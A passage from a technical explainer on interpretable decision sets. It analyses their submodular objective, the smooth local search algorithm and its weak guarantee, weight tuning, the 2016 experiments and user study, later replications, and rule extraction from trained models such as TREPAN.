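With all weights still equal to 1, adding the rule "if over 60 and high BMI, then diabetes" to the empty set raises the score by 1. The rule gains three points for covering three patients correctly and one for describing a new class, and loses three for adding one rule and two predicates. Adding it to a set that already contains "if no exercise, then diabetes" lowers the score by 4, because only patient 3 is newly covered, diabetes already has a rule, and two patients now satisfy both rules. If the set also contains "if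 exercise, then healthy", adding the rule lowers the score by 5, because it and the healthy rule predict different classes for patient 3.

The same holds for every term of the score. Adding a given rule changes $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_6$ by the same amount, whatever else is in the set. A rule's overlap penalties in $f_3$ and $f_4$ can only grow as the set gets larger, because there are more rules to overlap with. $f_5$ counts each class at most once, and $f_7$ counts each case at most once. A sum of submodular terms with non-negative weights is also submodular, so the whole score is too.

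The score is not monotone, because an extra rule can lower it, as in the example. The simplest greedy algorithm, which adds the best remaining rule at each step, is therefore unsuitable, since its usual guarantee assumes that adding a rule never lowers the score.

### Smooth local search

Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009), in *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions*, gave the first algorithms that guarantee a share of the best score for functions of this kind, provided the function is never negative. They proved that even a set chosen by tossing a fair coin for each element has an expected score of at least 1/4 of the maximum. The guarantee rises to about 1/3 for a local search that adds or removes one element at a time, and to about 2/5 for smooth local search, their best algorithm, which Lakkaraju and colleagues adopted.

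Smooth local search keeps a working set $A$ of promising rules, but does not score $A$ itself. It scores random sets based on $A$, in which each rule from $A$ appears with probability 2/3 and every other candidate with probability 1/3. A rule therefore has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other rules, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. With $n$ candidate rules, the steps are:

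1. Start with $A$ empty.
2. Estimate the best possible score, $F^*$, by scoring a random half of the candidates.
3. For each candidate, draw many random sets based on $A$, and estimate how much higher the average score is with the candidate than without it. Keep drawing until the standard error is below $F^*/n^2$.
4. If a candidate outside $A$ raises the average by more than $2F^*/n^2$, add it to $A$ and return to step 3.
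5. If a candidate in $A$ lowers the average by more than $2F^*/n^2$, remove it from $A$ and return to step 3.
6. When no candidate qualifies for either change, draw one more random set based on $A$ and return it.

The thresholds in steps 4 and 5 ensure that the search ends. Every change to $A$ raises the average score by at least $F^*/(3n^2)$, and the average can't exceed $F^*$, so there can be at most $3n^2$ changes.

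Lakkaraju and colleagues run the algorithm twice. The first run returns a set drawn with the same probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the second returns every candidate not in $A$. They keep whichever set scores higher. Its expected score is at least $(2/5 - o(1))F^*$, where $o(1)$ is an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

This final step is odd for a method that aims at short models. Suppose there are 100 candidates and the search has found ten excellent rules. The first run returns about 37 rules on average, of which 30 are random picks from the 90 that the search didn't choose. The second run returns all of those 90. A set from the first run contains on average at least a third of all candidates, so it will rarely have 15 rules or fewer unless there are only a few dozen candidates. Filip and Kliegr's software and the original code also offer a deterministic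 local search without this random final step.

By 2016, smooth local search was no longer the best known algorithm for this problem, although Lakkaraju and colleagues described it that way. Later work had raised the approximation factor from 0.40 to 0.41 and then 0.42, and a 2012 conference paper reached 1/2. The journal version is Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *A Tight Linear Time (1/2)-Approximation for Unconstrained Submodular Maximization*. Zhang and Gionis cite it for the better factor on the decision set objective.

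The newer algorithm is also much simpler. It starts with two sets, one empty and one containing every candidate, and processes each candidate once. Let $a$ be the gain from adding the candidate to the first set and $b$ the gain from removing it from the second, with negative gains counted as zero. The algorithm adds the candidate to the first set with probability $a/(a+b)$ and otherwise removes it from the second. If both gains are zero, it adds the candidate to the first set. At the end the two sets are identical. Feige and colleagues had already proved that any algorithm that can only evaluate the scores of sets needs exponentially many evaluations to guarantee more than 1/2.

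### What the guarantee is worth

A guarantee of 40% of the best possible score sounds substantial, but the constants in the score can make it empty. Take 1,000 cases, 50 combinations of up to four predicates, two classes, and weights all equal to 1. A set with no rules has no penalties, so its score is the sum of the constants:

$$F(\emptyset) = 50 + 200 + 2{,}500{,}000 + 2{,}500{,}000 + 0 + 50{,}000 + 0 = 5{,}050{,}250$$

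Rules can add to this only through $f_5$, which is at most 2, and $f_7$, which is at most 1,000, so no set can score more than 5,051,252. The empty set achieves at least 99.98% of the best possible score, far above the guaranteed 40%, although it describes nothing and gives every case the default class.

Equal weights are a realistic choice. A benchmark script for the method, *evalIDS.py*, sets all seven weights to 1 and passes 50 candidate rules to smooth local search.

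The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let $K$ be the score of the empty set:

$$K = \lambda_1 M + \lambda_2 LM + (\lambda_3 + \lambda_4)NM^2 + \lambda_6 NM$$

If the best set scores $K + G$, the guarantee excludes the empty set only when $\tfrac{2}{5}(K + G) > K$, which means $G > \tfrac{3}{2}K$. With $C$ classes, $G$ is at most $\lambda_5 C + \lambda_7 N$, so the weights have to satisfy at least

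$$\lambda_5 C + \lambda_7 N > \tfrac{3}{2}K$$

In the example, with the other weights at 1, $\lambda_7$ would have to be above about 7,575. Covering one new case correctly would then outweigh covering 7,575 cases wrongly, and the data has only 1,000 cases, so the score would hardly penalise errors. Even with both overlap terms switched off, $\lambda_7$ would have to be about 75 times the other weights. The newer factor of 1/2 lowers the original requirement to about 5,050, which is still unreasonably high.

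More data does not help, because $N$ appears on both sides and nearly cancels out. More combinations make the problem worse, because $K$ grows with $M^2$. With 500 combinations instead of 50, $\lambda_7$ would have to exceed about 750,000.

The constants also interfere with the search. The example has 100 candidate rules, so with an accurate estimate of $F^*$ a rule must raise the average score by more than 1,010 points to enter $A$, but no rule can raise it by more than 999. Estimating $F^*$ from a random half of the candidates lowers the threshold somewhat, but rarely enough for a rule to enter. Sampling error aside, $A$ stays empty, and the algorithm returns either a random third of the candidates or all of them. The random third still easily satisfies the guarantee, since its expected score is at least 88% of the maximum. This random selection may partly explain why Filip and Kliegr found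 that repeated runs of smooth local search can return quite different sets.

A local search that accepts any improvement would avoid this problem, because the constants cancel when one score is subtracted from another. But it would not be guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

The theorem also has a gap, because its guarantee requires a score that is never negative, and the score can be negative for some weights, for instance if only $\lambda_1$ is above zero. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the score is never negative. Their first term, $f_1$, is $M$ minus the number of rules, and they treat $M$ as the largest possible number of rules. But each combination can appear once with every class, so there are $MC$ candidates. With 50 combinations and two classes, $f_1$ can fall to −50 and $f_2$ to −200. With six classes, as in the medical data, the random half of the candidates in step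 2 contains about $3M$ rules, so $f_1$ starts at around $-2M$. The total may still be positive if the other terms are large enough.

Replacing $M$ with $MC$ in the constants closes the gap but weakens the guarantee further. In the example, the constants rise to 20,100,500 and the required $\lambda_7$ to about 30,150.

The method may well still choose good rules, because its score ranks rule sets sensibly, as it did for the ten patients. But the 2/5 guarantee is not evidence that the search has found a good set.

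### Guarantees without large constants

The constants are there because guaranteeing a share of the maximum makes little sense when scores can be negative. Feige and colleagues note that for unrestricted submodular functions, it is NP-hard to determine whether the maximum is above zero. They suggest subtracting the function's lowest value from every score, which is close to what Lakkaraju and colleagues do. The guarantee then applies to how far a set of rules scores above the worst set. When the worst set is the one containing every candidate rule, nearly any short list of rules scores far above it.

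Yang and colleagues use a similar objective for rules that predict a single class, but they leave out the constants. They split the score into a revenue, which grows with the number of class members covered, and a cost for errors, overlap and length. An adapted greedy algorithm then guarantees

$$\text{revenue} - \text{cost} \;\geq\; 0.63 \times \text{revenue of the best set} - \text{cost of the best set}$$

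If the best set has a revenue of 1,000 and a cost of 200, its profit is 800, and the algorithm is guaranteed to find a set with a profit of at least 432. That is a useful guarantee because the empty set has a profit of zero. If the cost is 700, however, the guaranteed profit is −68, which is worse than the empty set's. The guarantee also requires the algorithm to find the best possible rule at every step. Yang and colleagues consider this impractical for most real data, so they use an approximate search instead.

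Zhang and Gionis avoid negative scores by rewarding differences between rules instead of penalising overlap. Their score adds the quality of the rules to the distances between them, where two rules are far apart if they cover mostly different cases. An empty set scores zero, so their guarantee of at least half the maximum score excludes it. But extra rules never lower the score, so the method needs a separate limit on the number of rules.

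Chen and Kuhnle (2026), in *Curvature Beyond Positivity*, proved a guarantee for every submodular function, including those with negative values. The guaranteed share depends on the function's curvature, a measure of how far it is from adding up a fixed value for each element. Their result could in principle apply to the decision set score with the constants removed, but how much it would guarantee depends on how strongly the candidate rules overlap.

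### Tuning the weights

The seven weights are hard to set by hand because the terms have different scales. With 1,000 cases, adding a rule lowers $f_1$ by one point, but if the rule shares 100 cases with another rule, it also lowers $f_3$ or $f_4$ by 100 points. Equal weights therefore make overlap far more important than the number of rules. The balance also changes with the amount of data, since overlaps and errors grow with the number of cases while the number of rules does not. Filip and Kliegr suggest that rescaling the terms might help. CORELS has a single weight that is easier to interpret, since it is the share of cases that an extra rule must correct.

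Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the data to tune the weights by coordinate ascent, which changes one weight at a time and keeps the changes that improve the result. For each choice of weights, they ran the algorithm to select a new set of rules and measured its AUC on the reserved data. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, here averaged over the classes. The model ranks cases by probability, which it takes from the precision of the rule that decides each case.

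The chosen weights also had to produce a set within these limits:

- at most 15 rules
- at most ten predicates per rule on average
- at least one rule for every class
- at most 15% of cases without a rule
- an average overlap of at most 10% of cases per pair of rules

The last limit is weaker than it looks, because a set could meet it even if no case had a single clear rule. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs. If every case satisfied five of the 15 rules, each case would lie in the overlap of ten pairs, and the average overlap would be 10/105, or 9.5%. The sets that Lakkaraju and colleagues learned presumably had much less overlap, because the default class and the tie-break together decided at most 22% of cases.

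Tuning takes a lot of computation because every trial repeats the whole selection. It is also unreliable when the selection is random, because a new weight may appear to improve the AUC only by chance. The reserved data can be small, too. In the school records that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, 5% is about 1,090 students, and only some of them had dropped out.

Some researchers have moved the limits into the selection step because the limits, unlike the weights, refer to things a reader can see. Antony and colleagues object that the weights of interpretable decision sets have no clear interpretation. Their method maximises coverage under fixed limits on the number of rules and on the rules' length, accuracy and overlap. Lakkaraju and colleagues, in their version for explaining black boxes, keep a weighted score but turn the size limits into fixed constraints.

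### From rules to predictions

The chosen rules still need a default class and a tie-break to classify every case. Filip and Kliegr's software can set the default to the most common class among the cases that satisfy no rule, rather than the most common class overall. This is likely to be a better guess because those are the cases that receive the default.

The tie-break follows the rule with the highest F1 score, which can be the wrong rule. Patient 3 in the exercise set matches two rules. "If over 60 and high BMI, then diabetes" has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/5, so its F1 score is 0.75. "If exercise, then healthy" has a precision and a recall of 4/5, so its F1 score is 0.80. The model therefore predicts that patient 3 is healthy, although the patient has diabetes.

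The term $f_7$ still counted patient 3 as correctly covered, because one of the two matching rules was right. The exercise set therefore scored 9 on that term and the BMI set scored 8, although both sets classify eight of the ten patients correctly. None of the seven terms depends on the model's final predictions, which are used only during tuning, to compute the AUC on the reserved 5% of the data.

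## How well have interpretable decision sets held up in tests?

Lakkaraju and colleagues first tested interpretable decision sets in 2016, with experiments and a user study. They concluded that the sets were about as accurate as the leading classifiers, smaller than other rule-based models and far easier to understand. Other researchers have since tested the method on public data and usually got worse results.

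### Accuracy in the 2016 experiments

The experiments used three datasets. The first covers 86,152 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The model had to predict whether each would cause no trouble, miss a court date, commit a non-violent crime or commit a violent one. The second contains the records of 21,713 students from grades 6 to 8, and the model had to predict whether they would finish high school on time, finish late or drop out. The third contains the medical records of 150,743 patients, and the model had to predict which of six diseases each had.

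Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their method with three other rule learners: CN2, CBA and the Bayesian decision lists of Letham and colleagues. They also compared it with a single decision tree, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability), and a random forest and a boosted model with 50 trees each. The table gives each method's AUC as a percentage, where 50 is no better than guessing.

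| Method | Bail | Students | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
| Random forest | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| CN2 | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| CBA | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
| Decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Interpretable decision set | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |
| Bayesian decision list | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |

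The decision sets ranked sixth of eight methods on every dataset. They trailed the random forest by 1.1 points on the bail data, 2.0 on the student data and 2.7 on the medical data. The medical gap matters most because no method did much better than chance there. The forest scored 13.9 points above chance and the decision set 11.2, about a fifth less.

Three much older methods, CN2, CBA and the plain decision tree, also had a higher AUC than the decision set on all three datasets. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' significance tests, the decision set was comparable to these methods on the bail and student data but worse on the medical data. Their abstract's claim that decision sets are as accurate as state-of-the-art methods is generous.

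Part of the gap may come from how AUC treats ties. A decision set takes its probabilities from the precision of the rule that decides each case, so 12 rules can produce only about a dozen different probabilities. Many patients then tie, and AUC counts each tie as half a success. A forest of 50 trees can usually give the same patients different probabilities.

### How short are the rules?

A small loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if the rules are easier to read. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this on the medical data.

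| Method | Rules | Mean rule length | Overlap | Share uncovered | Diseases described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable decision set | 12 | 3.17 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 6 of 6 |
| Bayesian decision list | 11 | 8.46 | 0 | 0.18 | 4 of 6 |
| CBA | 32 | 8.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 6 of 6 |
| CN2 | 38 | 9.78 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 6 of 6 |

Decision sets can be compared directly with CN2 because both methods produce unordered rules here. The decision set has a third as many rules as CN2, and they are a third as long. However, Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed CN2 up to ten predicates per rule, and with an average of 9.78, most of its rules must have reached that limit. A lower limit would have shortened them but reduced accuracy by an unknown amount.

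Whether a decision set has shorter rules than a decision list depends on how one counts. Lakkaraju and colleagues count a rule's length in a list as its own predicates plus those of every earlier rule, since a reader has to check that the earlier rules failed. The six rules in the decision list they print from the medical data have 3, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 predicates of their own, an average of 1.7. Counted their way, the lengths are 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, an average of 6.7. The decision set printed beside it has seven rules with an average of 2.6 predicates, so its rules are longer than the list's by the first count and much shorter by the second.

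Counting the earlier rules makes sense if the reader wants to know exactly when a rule applies. It is less suitable for someone following one patient down the list, because they stop at the first rule that matches. The number of rules is the same either way, and the Bayesian list has slightly fewer than the decision set, although it leaves out two rare blood cancers.

The figure of 8.60 for CBA can't be right under the stated definition. Every rule has at least one predicate, so the first rule of a list has a length of at least 1, the second at least 2, and so on. The average for a list of 32 rules must therefore be at least 16.5. Either Lakkaraju and colleagues counted CBA's rules differently or the number is a mistake.

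The overlap of 0.09 is also puzzling. Overlap is defined as the share of patients who satisfy both rules of a pair, averaged over all pairs. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so the average patient would satisfy both rules in about six of them. But the default class and the tie-break together decided at most 22% of cases, and 13% of the patients satisfied no rule, so at most 9% can have satisfied two or more. Those patients could produce an average of 0.09 only if every one of them satisfied all 12 rules. More likely, 0.09 is the share of patients who satisfied at least two rules, which would fit the 22% exactly. In that case, a single rule decided the prediction for 78% of the patients.

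### Removing parts of the score

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested what each part of the score contributes by removing the parts one at a time and learning new rules from the medical data.

| Terms removed | AUC | Overlap | Share uncovered | Mean rule length | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 3.17 | 12 |
| Precision ($f_6$) | 51.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 3.19 | 12 |
| Recall ($f_7$) | 53.38 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 3.18 | 11 |
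| Overlap ($f_3$, $f_4$) | 61.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 11 |
| Conciseness ($f_1$, $f_2$) | 63.64 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 6.88 | 14 |
| Classes ($f_5$) | 59.28 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 10 |

Without the conciseness terms, the AUC rises to 63.64, only 0.28 points below the random forest. About nine tenths of the gap between the decision set and the forest therefore comes from keeping the rules short, and very little comes from leaving them unordered. The more accurate set is much longer, with 14 rules averaging 6.88 predicates, or about 96 predicates in total instead of 38.

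Avoiding overlap appears not to reduce the AUC. Without the overlap terms, the overlap rises from 0.09 to 0.16, but the AUC hardly changes. Without the class term, the method produces no rule for myelofibrosis, one of the two rare blood cancers.

The result for recall is hard to reconcile with the formula. Only the recall term rewards a second rule for the same class, because $f_5$ counts each class once and the other terms are penalties. If the penalties have any weight, the best set without the recall term has at most one rule for each of the six diseases. The set reported without that term has 11 rules and still covers 86% of the patients, so the search did not find the highest-scoring set.

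Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute the higher share of uncovered patients in the "precision" row to the removal of the precision term, which they say ensures coverage. But $f_6$ penalises a rule for each case it covers wrongly, so removing it should encourage broader rules. These mismatches, and the lack of standard errors, make the smaller differences in the table unreliable. The effect of the conciseness terms is more credible because it is large and goes in the expected direction.

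### The user study

Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list, both learned from the medical data, and answered 12 questions online. Ten were true-or-false questions about an invented patient. One example is whether you can be absolutely sure that a smoker with a respiratory illness has lung cancer. With the printed decision set, the answer is no, because the rule also requires an age of at least 50. For the other two questions, students described in writing all the patients whom the model assigns to a particular disease.

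| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions, share correct | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| True-or-false questions, seconds per answer | 28 | 36 |
| Descriptions, share correct | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Descriptions, seconds per correct answer | 113 | 397 |
| Descriptions, words per correct answer | 31 | 121 |

The difference in the descriptions is very large. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that people were three times more accurate with decision sets, but 0.81 is nearly five times 0.17. Both shares have a standard error of 0.06, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

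The average time and word count for the lists are much less certain because they come from few descriptions. Two evaluators marked each description as right or wrong, and Lakkaraju and colleagues dropped those on which the evaluators disagreed. The evaluators agreed on 89.36%, which corresponds to 84 of the 94 descriptions that 47 students would write at two each. If half of the 84 were about lists, the 17% that were correct amount to only seven, and the averages of 397 seconds and 121 words come from those seven.

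The marking also favoured decision sets. A correct description had to cover every rule for the disease and respect the if-then-else structure, so anyone who had a list needed to spell out its negations. In the printed list, the patients with depression are those who are not smokers of at least 50 with a respiratory illness, and who meet one of three conditions:

- They are at risk of depression.
- They have headaches and dizziness, but not the combination of BMI and age in the diabetes rule.
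- They have a disposition to tiredness, but neither that combination nor frequent doctor's visits.

A student who wrote "people at risk of depression, people with headaches and dizziness, and people who tire easily" would have failed, although that answer might be right for most patients. Nobody measured how many patients it would misclassify.

Decision sets also have exceptions. When a patient satisfies several rules, a tie-break chooses the prediction, so a patient who satisfies a diabetes rule may be assigned a different disease. The marking guidelines did not require students to mention this, so a description of the diabetes patients could be marked correct even if it included some whom the model assigns to lung cancer. The omission is fairly small if about 9% of patients satisfied several rules, but students given a decision list had to get the equivalent detail right.

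The true-or-false questions are a fairer test because they don't require long descriptions. The students still did clearly better with the decision set, getting 3% of these questions wrong, compared with 18% with the list.

The study has other limits. The students already knew about logical conjunctions and if-then-else statements. People without that training might do worse with both formats, and the gap between the formats might differ. The study used only one dataset and one kind of list. The set and the list were different classifiers, so the result mixes the effect of the format with the effect of what the rules said. The students only had to report what the model predicts, so the study didn't test whether a doctor or a judge would make better decisions with a decision set than with a list or with no model at all.

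### Running the method again

Filip and Kliegr published the first independent implementation, PyIDS, in 2019. They couldn't repeat the 2016 experiments because the original datasets were not public. The original code also lacked a function for making predictions, so they wrote one from the description in the paper. In one test, they ran both programs on the Titanic data with the deterministic search and got the same rules. Filip and Kliegr point out that one match does not prove that the programs always produce the same rules.

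Repeated runs of smooth local search produced quite different rule sets, which matters more for a model that people read than for one that only makes predictions. Two rule sets can be equally accurate and still give a doctor different ideas about who gets diabetes. If the rules change from one run to the next, the doctor shouldn't treat any single rule as a finding about the disease.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had reported learning from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes, but Filip and Kliegr also could not match that speed. PyIDS was up to several orders of magnitude faster than Lakkaraju and colleagues' published code, but it still needed about four seconds for 35 candidate rules on a dataset of 150 flowers. On public datasets as large as the original ones, both programs took too long to be practical. Filip and Kliegr did not settle what caused the discrepancy.

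The problem was the number of candidate rules, since the number of cases hardly affected the running time of PyIDS. Thirty-five candidates is very few. The medical rules averaged 3.17 predicates, so at least one had four or more. Apriori must also have found every smaller combination of those four, which makes 15 combinations in all and, with six diseases, 90 candidates. The other 11 rules would add many more.

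Dash and colleagues had already met the same obstacle in 2018, when they could not run the original code in a practical time with more than 1,000 candidates. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), a follow-up to their paper, repeats this finding. Antony and colleagues did obtain results with as many as 1,530 candidates, and with 318 candidates on a dataset of 145,028 patients. The method is therefore usable on large datasets if the user first reduces the candidates to a few hundred.

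However, that reduction probably hurts accuracy. Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck (2023) write in *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* that methods that select from mined rules have a common weakness, which is that their accuracy depends strongly on the minimum support.

### Comparisons with rival methods

Most of the other evidence comes from researchers comparing interpretable decision sets with a competing method they were proposing. Dash and colleagues ran interpretable decision sets only on datasets with fewer than 900 candidates, at a minimum support of 5% instead of the original 1%. The table gives seven of their results as percentages of correct predictions on test data.

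| Dataset | Interpretable decision set | Column generation | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged banknotes | 65.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Indian liver patients | 71.5 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| Liver disorders | 51.0 | 59.7 | 57.1 |
| Pima diabetes | 68.4 | 74.1 | 73.4 |
| Blood donors | 76.2 | 77.9 | 78.9 |
| Breast tumours | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Telescope images | 72.0 | 85.3 | 84.5 |

The decision sets beat column generation, Dash and colleagues' own method, only on the Indian liver patients, and even that result is doubtful. Two other methods also scored 71.5% there and 76.2% on the blood donors, without any rules, by giving every case the most common class. The decision sets may have been no more accurate than always predicting that class on either dataset.

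These settings favoured interpretable decision sets in one way, because Dash and colleagues chose the weight on conciseness after seeing the test results. But the higher minimum support put the method at a disadvantage, and so did the format of the data. The original code was designed for numbers cut into intervals, such as ages 40 to 49, whereas the comparison used thresholds, such as "age over 40". Dash and colleagues suspect that this mismatch lowered the scores. It could explain much of the result on banknotes, where simple rules from other methods were almost perfect.

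Zhang and Gionis tuned all seven weights on reserved data, as the 2016 paper suggests, but could consider at most hundreds of candidates. They call the method rather unstable because the weights are so hard to tune. On recordings of fetal heart rates, it had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance, compared with 0.78 for their own method and 0.68 for CBA. Its three rules, of one predicate each, covered nearly the same cases. Avoiding such overlap is a central aim of interpretable decision sets, so the search or the tuning must have failed badly.

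On a dataset about contraceptive use, interpretable decision sets had an AUC of 0.49, but no method exceeded 0.55, so that result is weak evidence against them. Zhang and Gionis report no result for decision sets on the two largest datasets, which had 7,195 and 16,348 cases. Decision sets did reasonably well only on the dataset of 150 flowers, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.95 for Zhang and Gionis's own method.

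A later version of *QCBA* (2017), a paper on improving rules learned from numbers that an analyst has divided into ranges, covers more datasets. Across 22 of them, a reimplementation of interpretable decision sets averaged 60% accuracy. Adjusting the finished rules with the QCBA method raised this to 64% and made the models 78% smaller. Since the rules could be shortened this much while gaining accuracy, they were not close to the best short rules available.

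The settings here also differ from the original. The researchers chose them mainly to reduce the number of candidates enough for the program to run. They also ranked rules by a combination of confidence and support instead of the F1 score. This ranking places rules for rare classes lower.

Researchers who learn decision sets with SAT solvers have also criticised the method. In *A SAT-based approach to learn explainable decision sets*, Ignatiev, Pereira and colleagues (2018) identified drawbacks in earlier decision set methods, including overlapping rules, low accuracy and slow computation. Yu and colleagues write that this SAT-based learner was shown to "extensively outperform" interpretable decision sets. Their statement is not a second test, because they did not include interpretable decision sets in their own experiments, and Ignatiev is an author of both papers.

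SAT-based learners also have a problem with scale. When Yu and colleagues required rules with no training errors and searched for all classes' rules at once, their program finished on only 196 of 1,065 training sets within half an hour. A version that allowed some errors finished on 1,024.

### The coverage problem

In the most recent comparison, from June 2026, Antony and colleagues reported that interpretable decision sets covered only 35% of test cases on average across 12 datasets. Coverage ranged from 6% on census income data to 89% on dementia data. Their own best method covered 97%, with an average accuracy of 0.85, against 0.82 for interpretable decision sets.

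The small difference in accuracy shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to a rule-based model. On data from a bank marketing campaign, the decision sets covered 10% of customers and were right about 89% of them. Nearly nine in ten customers turned the bank down, so a model with no rules would have done about as well. For the other 90% of customers, the only explanation available is that no rule applied.

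The 87% coverage on the medical data in 2016 is consistent with this result, because Lakkaraju and colleagues had limited the share of uncovered cases during tuning. Antony and colleagues drew the weights from a range of 1 to 500 and took the candidates from boosted trees instead of Apriori. Low coverage is therefore avoidable, but the score itself does little to prevent it, and an analyst who doesn't set this limit may get a model that assigns most cases to its default class.

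### Which of the 2016 claims stand?

Nobody has repeated the full 2016 procedure on public data with the original minimum support, tuning limits and random search, so the later results do not directly refute the paper. However, five groups using different settings found heavy computing demands, weak accuracy or low coverage, and the paper's own tables showed that older rule learners had higher AUC. An analyst who mainly wants accurate rules has better choices, such as RIPPER or column generation. The claim about speed has held up least well, because researchers who had the original code could not reproduce it.

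The claim that interpretable decision sets are smaller holds against CN2 and CBA, which produced about three times as many rules. It holds against the Bayesian list only for readers who have to work out the full condition of each rule.

The user study remains the best evidence for decision sets, but it supports the format more than the algorithm. Students could describe a class from a few short, separate rules, and they would presumably have done as well with similar rules chosen by another program. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) still uses interpretable decision sets as a baseline, alongside several newer methods for learning short rules.

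The idea of penalising overlap has also gained support. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) shows that a person can work out a rigorous explanation of a prediction by hand if no case can satisfy two rules that predict different classes. Where such conflicts exist, finding the explanation can be NP-hard. Interpretable decision sets penalise conflicts but do not forbid them, so their readers may still face that problem.

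## How are rules extracted from a model that is already trained?

The decision sets in these tests were trained on true labels. The same algorithms can produce a surrogate for a model already in use, such as a bank's random forest, if that model's predictions replace the true labels.

### The basic recipe

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as the records of past applicants.
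2. Run the black box on them and record its predictions.
3. Train a rule learner on the inputs, with these predictions as the labels.
4. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs.

Step 3 can use any rule learner, including CN2 and RIPPER. The black box can label any input, so labelled data are practically unlimited. The analyst doesn't need true outcomes and can include applicants whose loans are still running, or even invented applicants. The inputs in step 4 have to be new because a rule learner can overfit a black box's predictions just as it can overfit true labels.

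*MAGIX* (Puri, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "model-agnostic" for methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs and therefore work for any classifier. Model-specific methods examine the model's parts, such as the branches of its decision trees. They can find conditions that the model actually tests, but each kind of model needs its own method, and outside auditors often can't see the model's parts.

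### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, an early model-agnostic method designed to turn a neural network into a decision tree. Many earlier methods required a special kind of network or training. Others assumed that each neuron behaves almost like an on-off switch, and Craven and Shavlik had found that these methods usually produced rule sets too complex to understand.

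Ordinary tree learners run short of data. Each question divides the cases, so the questions near the bottom of a tree depend on very few of them. With 303 patients, four even splits leave about 19 patients on each branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases wherever the data run thin:

1. Label the training cases with the network's predictions.
2. Choose the end point of the tree where a further question could raise fidelity most.
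3. If fewer than 1,000 cases reach that end point, generate new ones that satisfy every condition on the path to it, and run the network on them.
4. Find the question that best separates the predicted classes, and split the end point in two.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the tree has reached its size limit (15 questions in the experiments) or every end point almost certainly contains only one class.

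For step 2, TREPAN gives each end point $e$ the priority

$$\text{priority}(e) = \text{reach}(e) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(e))$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive there. An end point with 40% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.9 has a priority of 0.04. One with 10% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.5 has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first.

A TREPAN question can also take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?" For a bank, the conditions might be a missed payment, a low income and a large loan. Ordinary rules would need three separate pairs of predicates to express this.

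Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard tree learner trained on the true labels. The table gives percentages on test data and the average number of questions per tree.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN questions | C4.5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
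| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The trees trained on the network's predictions were more accurate than those trained on the true labels, although the difference was not significant for the promoters. Eshbaugh found the opposite for insurance costs. A likely reason for TREPAN's advantage is that it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. The form of the questions doesn't explain the advantage, because a third method that used the same form but was trained on the true labels was less accurate than TREPAN on all four datasets.

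One question in a TREPAN tree can list several conditions, so the number of questions understates the tree's size. For heart disease, TREPAN's trees had an average of 20.8 conditions and C4.5's had 17.5. TREPAN's tree was much smaller than C4.5's only for protein-coding DNA, with 36 conditions against 155.

### Which inputs should the black box label?

TREPAN generates a case by independently drawing each feature's value from its distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path. This ignores correlations between features, so TREPAN can produce impossible applicants, as a PD plot can.

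The choice of inputs determines which part of the black box's behaviour the rules describe. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A black box predicts default if $x_1$ is above 0.5 or if the two features differ by more than 0.3. The features never differ in real cases, so the rule "if $x_1$ is above 0.5, then default; otherwise repay" has a fidelity of 100%. If the analyst draws the two features independently, the same rule has a fidelity of only 75.5%. A rule learner trained on those inputs would add rules about the difference between the features, which never matters for a real applicant.

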